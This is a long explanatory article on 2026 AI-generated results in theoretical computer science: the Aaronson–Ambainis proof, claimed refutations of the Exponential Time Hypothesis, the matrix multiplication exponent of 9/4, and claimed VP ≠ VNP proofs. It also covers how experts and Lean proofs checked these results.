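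Each average is over all inputs, and inputs where f has the other value count as zero. If f is the first bit, with a weight of 1 on that bit, both averages are 1/2 and both sides equal 1. For the threshold function, each average is at least proportional to v/d² when t is close to the mean of p, so some bit has a large influence on f. Averaging over different thresholds then shows that some bit has a large influence on p.

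Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a similar plan in 2023, but it depended on a conjecture that used certificates for only one output value, such as f(x) = 1. Turturean's paper shows that this conjecture is false. The counterexample divides the bits into 2^w groups of w bits each and sets f(x) = 1 if some group is all ones. Every input with f(x) = 1 has a certificate of size w, yet no bit has influence above 2^(1−w). The example does not contradict the two-sided inequality, because every input with f(x) = 0 needs a certificate of size at least 2^w.

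To prove the inequality, Turturean rearranges the set A of inputs where f(x) = 1 so that each input moves as close as possible to its opposite, the input with every bit flipped. Which bits must flip depends on the certificates. For each i, let b_i be the number of inputs in A that leave A when bit i flips. The proof needs a rearrangement in which, for every i, bit i stays the same for at most b_i inputs.

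It uses a determinant to find one. The matrix has a row and a column for every input in A, and the entry for x and z is the product of the variables t_i over all bits i on which x and z agree. The determinant is a sum of signed terms, one for each rearrangement, and the power of t_i in a term is the number of inputs whose bit i the rearrangement leaves unchanged. Many terms cancel. Turturean shows that in the lowest-degree terms that remain, the power of t_i is at most b_i, and that at least one of these terms comes from a rearrangement that flips all the required bits.

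One can see this directly with a single bit. If A contains both 0 and 1, the matrix has t on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so its determinant is t² − 1. The lowest-degree term, −1, comes from swapping the two inputs, so every bit flips and b₁ = 0. If A contains only 1, the determinant is t. The input has to stay where it is, so b₁ = 1.

Blanc and colleagues show that without the required flips, a short bit-by-bit argument is enough. They know of no such argument for the full statement, and they call the signed sum over all rearrangements "the magical step".

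### Three days to a proof

Turturean chose the problem, built the harness and ran it. In the harness, many instances of one model searched the literature, proposed and tested ideas, and supervised each other. In his paper, he describes the model only as a non-public one from Anthropic. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, identifies it as Fable 5.2.

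According to the timeline in Turturean's appendix, the model instances began by bringing in older work, including a lemma by David Reimer about sets of bit strings, and setting the goal of extending it to fractional certificates. They proposed the central inequality before the determinant from which it follows. On the third day they wrote down the first complete proof, which gave an exponent of 22. When asked to apply the intermediate results to other open problems, the instances also improved the exponent, first to 11 and then to the final 7. Lean checked all three versions.

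People had asked the question in 2008. The paper credits the model with the approach and the proof. The model also wrote the first draft, which Turturean reviewed and edited. He reconstructed the timeline himself, and the paper does not say how many other problems the harness had attempted.

PSI shared the proof with specialists before announcing it. Blanc, Docter, Strassle and Tan worked through it and published their exposition on 10 November, four days after the announcement. They had recently proved a related simulation theorem for quantum algorithms with few rounds of queries. They used Anthropic's public models and state that neither Anthropic nor PSI paid them. They accept a weaker bound, proportional to v⁸/d¹², to shorten the proof, and they relate each step to earlier research. Yuen lacked this kind of context in August. According to UA.News, Aaronson considers the proof correct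 but does not fully understand it.

The same day, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published a different derivation in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They extend a yes-or-no function defined on only some inputs to all inputs, while keeping it easy to compute. If the function is defined on a fraction δ of the inputs and a quantum algorithm needs Q queries, their classical algorithm needs at most about Q⁶/(εδ)² queries and is right on all but a fraction ε of those inputs. They use only a special case of the central inequality from Turturean's paper, and they reprove that case in about two pages.

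The conjecture has a Lean proof, a full exposition by outside specialists and a second derivation, so it is the best-checked of the long-open conjectures that a model has proved. The formal statement is also fairly easy to confirm, since it involves only polynomials, averages and strings of bits.

Huffstutler and colleagues had worked on their approach with the help of ChatGPT 5.6 and 6 for four months before Turturean's announcement. They came up with similar ideas but never found the central inequality. This is a rare published record of a failed attempt on a problem that another AI system solved. The two attempts used different models, harnesses and formulations of the problem, so the record does not show which difference mattered.

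## The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). A month later, nobody had confirmed either refutation, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). By contrast, outside specialists published a full account of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within days. Both refutations are therefore still claims as of 28 November 2026, although several theorists already treat the hypothesis as false.

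### What the hypothesis rules out

A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false. Brute force tries them all, so each added variable roughly doubles the running time. Better algorithms have reduced this factor from 2 to about 1.31. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, implies that no algorithm can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

Refuting ETH requires solving 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), times a polynomial in the length of the formula, for every c above zero. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that the algorithm can be different for each c. OpenAI and Anthropic each claim a single subexponential algorithm, meaning one that runs in time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c.

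Both companies claim the same bound:

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The factor that multiplies n goes to zero very slowly. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for n = 65,536, about 0.66 for n = 2^100 and about 0.13 for n = 2^10,000.

This is far from a proof that P = NP, which would require a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. For n = 2^100, an n³-step algorithm takes 2^300 steps, while the claimed bound is about 2^(0.66 · 2^100). ETH implies that P ≠ NP, but P and NP could still differ if ETH is false.

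### From 3-SAT to other problems

A short reduction shows why so many results depended on ETH. The Independent Set problem asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them. Given a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, the reduction creates three nodes for each clause, one for each of its terms, and connects them in a triangle. Then, for each variable x, it connects every node labeled "x" to every node labeled "not x".

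If some assignment satisfies the formula, picking one true term from each clause gives m nodes with no edges between them. Conversely, an independent set of m nodes has exactly one node in each triangle and cannot contain both "x" and "not x", so making all the terms in the set true satisfies every clause. The graph has 3m nodes, so an algorithm that solves Independent Set on N nodes in time 2^(o(N)) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(m)).

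ETH concerns running time as a function of the number of variables, n, but a formula can have far more clauses than variables. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane solved this problem with the sparsification lemma. For any η above zero, it replaces a formula with at most 2^(ηn) formulas, each with at most a constant times n clauses. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. Running the fast algorithm on all of them takes time 2^(ηn + o(n)), which contradicts ETH if η is small enough. So under ETH, Independent Set has no subexponential algorithm.

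### Anthropic's algorithm

Both models found their algorithms on 16 October, according to Novaknown. Anthropic says that its model came up with both the approach and the proof without human input, using 14 million output tokens.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how the algorithm works. It counts satisfying assignments, which also shows whether any exist. It first turns the count into a problem that Majdoddin calls the clique sum. This problem has K nodes, with an edge between every two nodes and a string of λ bits on each edge. Each node has a table with one number for every combination of strings on its edges. Each way of choosing all the strings therefore selects one entry from each table, and the clique sum is the total, over all such choices, of the product of the K selected entries.

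To see how a formula fits this form, split its clauses among the nodes. If two nodes share a variable, put its value on the edge between them. Let a table entry be 1 if the values on the node's edges satisfy all its clauses and 0 otherwise. The product is then 1 exactly when every clause holds, so the sum counts the satisfying assignments. (If more than two nodes share a variable, several edges carry copies of it, and the tables contain 0 wherever the copies disagree. If only one node uses a variable, its table counts the values that work.)

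With three nodes, the clique sum is a matrix problem. Each table is an N-by-N matrix with N = 2^λ, and the sum is the trace of the product of the three matrices. Trying all strings takes about N³ steps, while Strassen's method takes about N^2.81. The algorithm looks for similar savings in much larger networks:

1. It gives each end of an edge its own copy of the string and adds a test that the two copies are equal.
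2. It rewrites the product of the tests on a set of edges as an exact sum of terms with plus and minus signs. The algorithm can evaluate each term cheaply if it chooses the right order for that term.
3. It merges groups of nodes, one term at a time. This leaves a clique sum with fewer nodes, to which it applies the same procedure.

Majdoddin proves that this approach gains nothing over standard methods for three nodes. For four nodes, two standard families of methods need at least N⁴ steps, while the new approach takes about N^3.93. The 3.93 exponent relies on recent preprints about fast matrix multiplication.

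The running time follows from repeating the procedure. Each level of recursion squares K, the number of nodes the method can handle, and multiplies the running-time exponent per bit by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to 1/√(log K). For a formula with m clauses, log K can be proportional to log m, which gives a running time of 2^(O(m/√(log m))). The bound in terms of variables also needs sparsification. To keep the number of formulas subexponential, η must now shrink as n grows, which increases the number of clauses per variable in the resulting formulas. The extra factor log log n comes from the logarithm of that density.

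### OpenAI's algorithm

OpenAI's paper gives two algorithms, one in the main text and one in an appendix. Both count solutions, as Anthropic's does. Majdoddin's analysis suggests that the two companies' proofs differ substantially, although GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* calls them almost identical. He defines a class of algorithms that rewrite and merge networks as described above, and proves limits on how fast they can be. The class includes Anthropic's algorithm but not OpenAI's. The two also behave differently as the input grows, since OpenAI's main algorithm is plain exhaustive search until the formula has about 2^(10.9 billion) variables. These differences give some support to the companies' accounts that the models worked independently.

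### An algorithm nobody can use

The bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on astronomically large inputs. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin and, independently, Tulsyan calculate a crossover point of 2^33,858, or about 10^10,192, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT formulas, Majdoddin estimates that the algorithm as published overtakes the best earlier algorithms at 2^(2.2 trillion) variables.

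This does not weaken the theorem, because ETH concerns running time as n grows without limit. A refutation has to show that, for every c, the running time stays below 2^(cn) from some size onward, and that size can be arbitrarily large. But for every formula anyone could write down, the older algorithms are still the best available.

Majdoddin's better accounting lowers the first crossover point only to about 2^420 and the second only to about 2^(8.6 billion). He also argues that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so a practical version would need a new idea. Majdoddin wrote the paper with Claude models, which developed the proofs under his direction. The paper's new limits are also still claims, although calculations by two other people agree with some of its crossover points.

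### What the Lean proofs cover

Both companies published Lean proofs. OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The factor multiplying n still goes to zero, so the weaker theorem would also refute ETH. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem with the same bound as its paper.

Checking that each formal theorem matches the printed one is a separate task, and it is harder for a theorem about running times than for a simple inequality. Anthropic's paper says that "AI models, not a mechanical check" compared its Lean proof with the printed one, and that other instances of the same models reviewed the Lean proof. These instances may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that readers could check it, but wrote that it knew of no person who had. OpenAI does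 not name anyone who compared the formal and printed versions of its theorem. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both formal statements, but did not compare them with the papers.

The Lean proofs also measure time on a theoretical machine, while the papers count steps on a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who builds his tools with Claude, reported on 6 November that he had connected the two models for both proofs. Claude agents wrote the argument. Some of its steps are still in prose, and it applies to modified copies of the companies' files. The difference between the models matters little for ETH, because standard models of computation can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown. Squaring a running time of 2^(o(n)), for example, only doubles the exponent, so the running time stays subexponential.

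### The review

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its proof, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, both at the University of California, San Diego. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis, and Williams had publicly doubted it. Novaknown, citing *Science*, reports that the three reviewers signed no confidentiality agreement and took no payment. GeekWeek reports that academics criticized OpenAI for choosing its own reviewers. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers.

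The reviewers opened a public discussion site with the warning "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI asked them to write their own explanations and to make sure earlier researchers get credit for ideas the model used. The company says it will not seek academic credit for the discovery.

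*Science* reports that OpenAI's first write-up was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. As of 28 November, the reviewers had not issued a report or set a date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of the year, and a conference may follow in 2027.

Experts disagree on how much to trust the result. Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume ETH was false. Impagliazzo told *Science* that he was not 100% certain. Novaknown cites László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, in which Harald Helfgott found a serious error after 14 months. Babai repaired the proof, which had not been formalized. Such an error is less likely here because two different algorithms each have a Lean proof. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the formal definitions match the papers.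 A specialist could settle that without understanding either algorithm, but the check would not explain why the algorithms work.

### What the three reviewers think it means

In *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP interview published by The Standard, the reviewers reacted differently. Williams felt vindicated. He expects a major revolution in the field and thinks it is well worth joining. Paturi was surprised, but said the research built around ETH would not simply disappear. He encourages students to use the new tools while developing their own judgment.

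Impagliazzo was less cheerful. He would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking, which he believes is often more valuable than the solution. Until now, the researchers who solved problems were mostly the same ones who did the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. He expects AI to take over much or most of the solving and leave the verifying and explaining to people, perhaps only until the following year.

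Williams and Paturi also worry about companies controlling the models. Paturi points out that publishing a proof does not give other researchers access to the tool that produced it. Impagliazzo sees no present threat to computer security. But in Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, the French version of the interview, he adds that later work could expose data that people encrypted years ago.

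### Which results survive

Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. If the refutation is correct, their conditional theorems would no longer be evidence of hardness, but the reductions in their proofs would still be valid, and theorists could combine them with a weaker hypothesis.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt introduced in 1990. They show that SH is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)). The claimed algorithms do not contradict SH, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

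Most lower bounds carry over with a small loss. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with a total of s variables and clauses into an instance of size at most s^b. An algorithm that solved instances of size N in time 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^(1 − bε)), which contradicts SH. The table gives four examples from Brunner and colleagues, omitting polynomial factors.

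| Problem | Running time ruled out by ETH | Running time ruled out by SH |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set, n nodes | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Round trip through every node of a planar graph, n nodes | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Traveling salesman, n points in three-dimensional space | 2^(o(n^(2/3))) | 2^(n^(2/3−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The last row of the table is k × k Clique, in which the nodes form k rows of k and the task is to pick one node from each row so that all k are connected to each other. Trying every choice takes k^k = 2^(k log k) attempts. ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better, but SH does not even rule out one that takes time 2^(O(k)), because such an algorithm would only solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(s/log s)), which SH allows. Stefan Szeider has proposed making the hardness of k × k Clique a separate hypothesis.

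SH might also be false. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute it, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to use in that case. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* instead bases some results on the assumption about finding k connected nodes that Lanzinger used in place of ETH in his theorem.

### New algorithms

If ETH is false, some problems considered settled have faster algorithms. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most k edges can turn a graph into separate groups whose members are all connected to each other. Researchers had ruled out an algorithm that runs in time subexponential in k, assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to build one from any subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT.

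*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that Vertex Cover and Independent Set would have subexponential algorithms if the claimed result held, but finds no way to get them for several problems whose solution must be a connected set of nodes. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the claimed bound has an exponent of about n√(log n) · log log n, which is more than n, so trying every set of nodes would be faster.

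### What theorists expect for their own work

Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told *WIRED* that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Peter Jonsson of Linköping University expects the result to affect much of his research. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* quotes Lokshtanov calling the news "really cool and terrible at the same time". Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen finds the pace of AI results psychologically taxing for many people, but calls this one fantastic because it opens up so much to explore. His colleague Holger Dell told *Science* that the result was clearly a major breakthrough.

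*WIRED* said in a headline that AI had made decades of research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues reject this, and their table supports them for most of the problems it lists. Lokshtanov has more reason than most to worry, because several of the bounds that lose their logarithmic factor come from a paper he wrote with Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh.

### The Closest Vector Problem

OpenAI's August batch also included a hardness result that would hold even if ETH were false. A lattice is the set of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The Closest Vector Problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. An algorithm approximates it within a factor γ if it always finds a lattice point at most γ times as far from the target as the nearest one.

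Dinur, Kindler, Raz and Safra had proved that this is NP-hard in n dimensions for γ = n^(c/log log n), where c is a positive constant. The exponent goes to zero as n grows, so this factor is eventually smaller than any fixed power of n. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's model gave a direct reduction from 3-SAT that proves hardness for γ = n^(1/400). This would be the first hardness result for a fixed power of n, although the factor only reaches 2 in dimension 2^400. The conclusion assumes only that P and NP differ, so it does not depend on ETH.

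The result would not prove that lattice-based encryption is secure. This encryption relies on lattice problems being hard to approximate within much larger factors, typically above √n. Aharonov and Regev showed that approximation within about √n is probably not NP-hard, so a proof of security would need a different argument.

OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments, and that its researchers helped with the manuscripts and Lean proofs and take responsibility for their correctness. thezvi cautions in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the Lean proofs do not guarantee that the ten results prove what they assert. The hardness result was still a claim as of August 2026.

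## Claims on matrix multiplication and algebraic complexity

The refutations of ETH concern machines that work on bits, while algebraic complexity theory studies a more restricted kind of computation, in which the inputs are variables and a program can only do arithmetic with them. Between August and November 2026, AI models first slightly improved one of this field's lower bounds, then produced claimed answers to two of its central questions: how many operations it takes to multiply matrices, and whether the permanent of a matrix is hard to compute.

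### Circuits, determinants and permanents

An arithmetic circuit computes a polynomial using additions and multiplications, and its size is the number of these operations. Computing x² + 2xy + y² as written takes six operations, but adding x and y and multiplying the sum by itself takes only two.

For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, both are sums of n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. In the determinant, half of these products have a minus sign. If all the entries are 0 or 1, the permanent is the number of ways to assign n workers to n jobs when each worker can do only some of the jobs.

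NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the example of a 13-by-13 matrix, for which both sums have more than six billion products. The determinant is still easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another does not change it, so Gaussian elimination can simplify the matrix and finish in about n³ steps, or roughly 2,200 for n = 13. The permanent does change under such row operations. One of the best known methods for it, Ryser's formula, has one term for each non-empty set of columns. In the 2-by-2 case it is

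ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

For n = 13 this reduces six billion products to 8,191 terms, but the number of terms still doubles with each new column.

VP and VNP are the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, defined for families of polynomials. A family, such as the n-by-n determinants, is in VP if both its degree and its smallest circuit size grow at most polynomially with n. A family is in VNP if each polynomial is a sum, over all strings of 0s and 1s of some length polynomial in n, of terms computed by a family in VP. The permanent is in VNP because Ryser's formula writes it as such a sum, with each string selecting a set of columns.

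Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that VP and VNP differ. He also showed that every family in VNP reduces to the permanent, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. There, minus signs make no difference, so the permanent equals the determinant. In all other number systems, the conjecture is equivalent to saying that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits. As *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) explains, people had proved this only for circuits of constant depth, in which the number of layers of operations stays fixed as the matrix grows.

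### The August bound for the permanent

For circuits of any depth, the known lower bound was of order n², little more than the number of steps needed to read the n² entries. OpenAI's August batch raised it to order n² log log n. The extra factor grows very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 3.7 at n = 10,000 and reaches 10 only at n = 2^1,024. Aaronson nevertheless wrote that this result excited him more than any other in the batch.

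Two commenters on his blog who knew the field disagreed. One, signing as Robert, called the proof an application of a method that Walter Baur and Volker Strassen published in the 1980s. The method starts from Strassen's observation that each multiplication in a circuit can at most double the number of solutions of a system of equations. Setting xᵢᵏ = 1 for n separate variables gives a system with kⁿ solutions over the complex numbers, so computing all n powers takes at least log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k multiplications. Baur and Strassen added a way to convert any circuit for one polynomial into a circuit for all its partial derivatives, increasing its size by at most a constant factor. The derivatives of x₁ⁿ + … + xₙⁿ are multiples of the powers xᵢⁿ⁻¹, so this polynomial also needs on the order of n log n multiplications.

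For the permanent, the derivatives are the permanents of the matrices left after deleting one row and one column. Robert pointed out that the new bound is weaker than the one Baur and Strassen had obtained for other polynomials. In terms of the number of variables, N = n², the new bound is N log log N, while theirs is N log N. He regretted that a good training project for a student had gone to a company and had taught the field no new technique.

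The other commenter, Tuque Offsets, objected to how OpenAI presented the result. The comment said that the paper describes the classical techniques at length without proper credit and mentions the stronger bounds for other polynomials only after about 11 sections. The paper also suggests that the proof distinguishes the permanent from the determinant, because it fails for the determinant. But the same method works for the elementary symmetric polynomials, which are sums of all products of k different variables and are easy to compute. A method that gives lower bounds at least as strong for easy polynomials cannot show that the permanent is hard, so Tuque Offsets saw no route from this proof to VP ≠ VNP. The commenter did consider the application to the permanent non-trivial, and said it would have been science fiction for an AI a year earlier.

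Aaronson asked why, if the proof was so standard, the bound had stayed at n² for decades while the permanent was the focus of a famous research program. Robert answered that the program concerns a different measure, the size m of the smallest matrix whose determinant equals the n-by-n permanent. For example, the 2-by-2 permanent is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d), while the 3-by-3 permanent needs m = 7. Robert had never heard anyone ask the question about circuits. Aaronson replied that the question was fundamental, and that if people could easily have answered it and didn't, it was their own fault.

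Both may be right. The model seems to have found a gap that specialists could have filled but had overlooked, much as GPT-5 had supplied a known formula for the QMA proof. The complaint about credit extends beyond this result. Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the batch's most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least ten years. Lean cannot detect improper citation. According to noze, the main Lean files for the batch depend only on the three standard axioms, and the two commenters criticized the bound's novelty rather than its correctness.

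### The matrix multiplication exponent falls to 9/4

The upper bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, also improved slightly in August. Since 1990, most progress on ω had come from increasingly elaborate analyses of one construction by Coppersmith and Winograd. In the latest version of this analysis, each new bound comes from solving a large numerical optimization problem. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design a better algorithm for that problem, which reduced the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

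OpenAI then switched to an approach based on multiplying polynomials. By late September it had a bound of 2.258, and a manuscript dated 2 October proves ω ≤ 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. The table shows what the exponents mean for n = 10,000, with all constants set to 1.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Operations for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
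| Best bound before August 2026 | 2.371339 | 3.057 billion |
| With AlphaEvolve, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.053 billion |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 2.258 | 1.08 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Writing down the answer | 2 | 0.1 billion |

AlphaEvolve's improvement reduces the count by about 0.15%, and OpenAI's reduces it by two thirds. Nobody could obtain these savings in practice, because the constants omitted from the table are enormous for every method below Strassen's.

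OpenAI published the 9/4 bound on 6 October among 722 manuscripts from one internal model. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and had used an average of three hours of computation per solution. The prompt told it to resolve each problem even if the problem was open. The manuscripts form 372 families of results, so if each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. This is much higher than Fortnow's June estimate of one success in hundreds. However, OpenAI chose the problems, and some results may be wrong. The company soon withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

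### Pass's proof of the upper bound

OpenAI's proof shows that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but does not construct them. On 30 October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm for integer matrices and a self-contained proof. The algorithm replaces a product of large matrices of numbers with products of smaller matrices whose entries are long polynomials. This can save work because two polynomials with L coefficients each can be multiplied using 2L − 1 multiplications instead of L². One evaluates both polynomials at 2L − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point and reconstructs the product from the results.

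The central step multiplies one polynomial A by many others at a reduced cost. Suppose the others are P₁, …, P_{c+1}, and that A and all of these have L coefficients. Instead of multiplying A by each of them, compute the c products

A(P₁ − zP₂), A(P₂ − zP₃), …, A(P_c − zP_{c+1}).

Multiplying the second by z, the third by z² and so on, and then adding everything up, cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves

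AP₁ − z^c·AP_{c+1}.

If c is large enough, the two remaining products do not overlap, so the low powers of z give AP₁ directly. The first of the c products then gives AP₂, the second gives AP₃, and so on. This saves one multiplication, but each new factor has L + 1 coefficients instead of L, which cancels the saving.

The gain comes from OpenAI's idea of using the empty space between AP₁ and z^c·AP_{c+1}. If c is at least 3L − 1, at least L coefficients in that space are zero, and part of another product, AQ, fits there. Pass multiplies the coefficients of Q by a formal quantity ε and adds one of these scaled coefficients to each of the c factors, at a position already in use, so the factors do not get longer. In the empty space, dividing by ε recovers L coefficients of AQ. Everywhere else, Q contributes only multiples of ε, which disappear when ε is set to zero at the end. With L = 3 and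 c = 9, nine multiplications by polynomials with four coefficients give ten complete products and the three middle coefficients of an eleventh.

Pass then repeats the trick in 2d separate variables, which raises the gain (c + 2)/c to the power 2d. Some of the resulting products have the wrong form, and discarding them loses at most a factor of d + 1. Another interpolation removes the requirement that all the products share the factor A, and loses a further factor of less than 2. These losses become negligible for large d because the gain grows exponentially with d. One version of the construction reduces the number of columns of the matrices, and two similar versions reduce the other two dimensions.

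The number 9/4 comes from comparing what one round of this procedure gains with what it costs. A round makes the sides of the matrices shorter by a factor of about (1 + 2/c)^(4d). It also makes the polynomials longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c in each of 6d variables, which multiplies the cost by (1 + 3/c)^(6d). For large c, the logarithms of these factors are about 8d/c and 18d/c, and their ratio is 18/8 = 9/4. For a given c, Pass's exact formula for the exponent is

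(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This gives about 2.367 for c = 10, which is below AlphaEvolve's record, and about 2.261 for c = 100. Enough rounds produce a fixed scheme for multiplying v-by-v matrices with r multiplications, where log r / log v is close to 9/4. The scheme can be applied recursively in the same way as Strassen's, which has v = 2 and r = 7.

The upper bound ω ≤ 9/4 is an established theorem, because other specialists soon rederived it and extended it to every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) published one such derivation on 9 November in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) contains another derivation and a sketch of why the bound also holds for schemes that use only integer coefficients.

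*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) also proves that no combination of these ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. This limit applies only to this method, so as of October, an algorithm based on a different idea could still have reached an exponent of 2, which many specialists expected to be the true value.

### The claim that 9/4 is optimal

On 24 November, OpenAI published a 111-page preprint claiming that no algorithm can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, so that ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the theorem and its proof. For every n ≥ 2, any circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices would need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, this lower bound is 500 million.

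Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², were constant multiples of n², so they did not rule out ω = 2. The new bound is larger than Bläser's once n exceeds 625. It is weak for small matrices. For 4-by-4 matrices, it shows only that at least 12 multiplications are needed, while AlphaEvolve's scheme uses 48.

Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* mentions a related bound of n^(9/4) on the border rank, which is the number of multiplications needed when a scheme may approximate the product arbitrarily closely, as Pass's schemes do before he removes ε. If this bound is correct, schemes that use ε cannot bring the exponent below 9/4 either.

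The proof is a reduction to a problem that seems unrelated, checking whether a list of words contains a repeated entry. It uses tensor networks, which are networks of number tables with shared indices, like the clique sums in Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. In Maier's account, the argument has four steps:

1. Build a network that detects repeated words, using nodes that each depend on at most three bits. One way is to sort the list, because equal words then end up next to each other and it is enough to compare neighbors.
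2. Suppose some algorithm multiplies matrices with an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin. Use it to compress the network into a cheaper one that does the same job.
3. Repeat the compression until the network is as cheap as desired.
4. Compare this with a separate lower bound, according to which the cost per input bit of such networks cannot fall below a fixed power of the word length. The bound holds even if one network checks many lists at once and shares work among them.

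The last two steps contradict each other, so no such algorithm can exist. The value 9/4 comes from a geometric picture in which the complexity of a tensor behaves like a distance. The three indices in a matrix product form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms. Most of the 111 pages derive the compression from this picture. The lower bound in step 4 depends on companion papers that OpenAI released the same day.

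The Lean theorem states that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field, so it covers both the upper and the lower bound. It applies to circuits that add, subtract and multiply, while the preprint also allows division. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions do not help over infinite fields. The Lean theorem does not cover the exact bound of n^(9/4)/2. Maier read the formal statement and found it short and clear, but he did not run the check. As of 30 November, he knew of no independent run and no public assessment by a specialist, so the lower bound is still a claim.

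### Two papers on VP and VNP

On 23 November, a day before the ω preprint, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP differ. Anthropic's came first by about six hours, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, which also reports that the two proofs take different approaches.

Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and has roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the paper claims that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix size. It claims the same for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which has one term for every round trip through all n nodes of a graph, and claims that both bounds also apply to circuits that only approximate these polynomials. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is as hard as anything in VNP even in number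 systems where 1 + 1 = 0, which make the permanent easy, so the second bound would extend the separation to every field.

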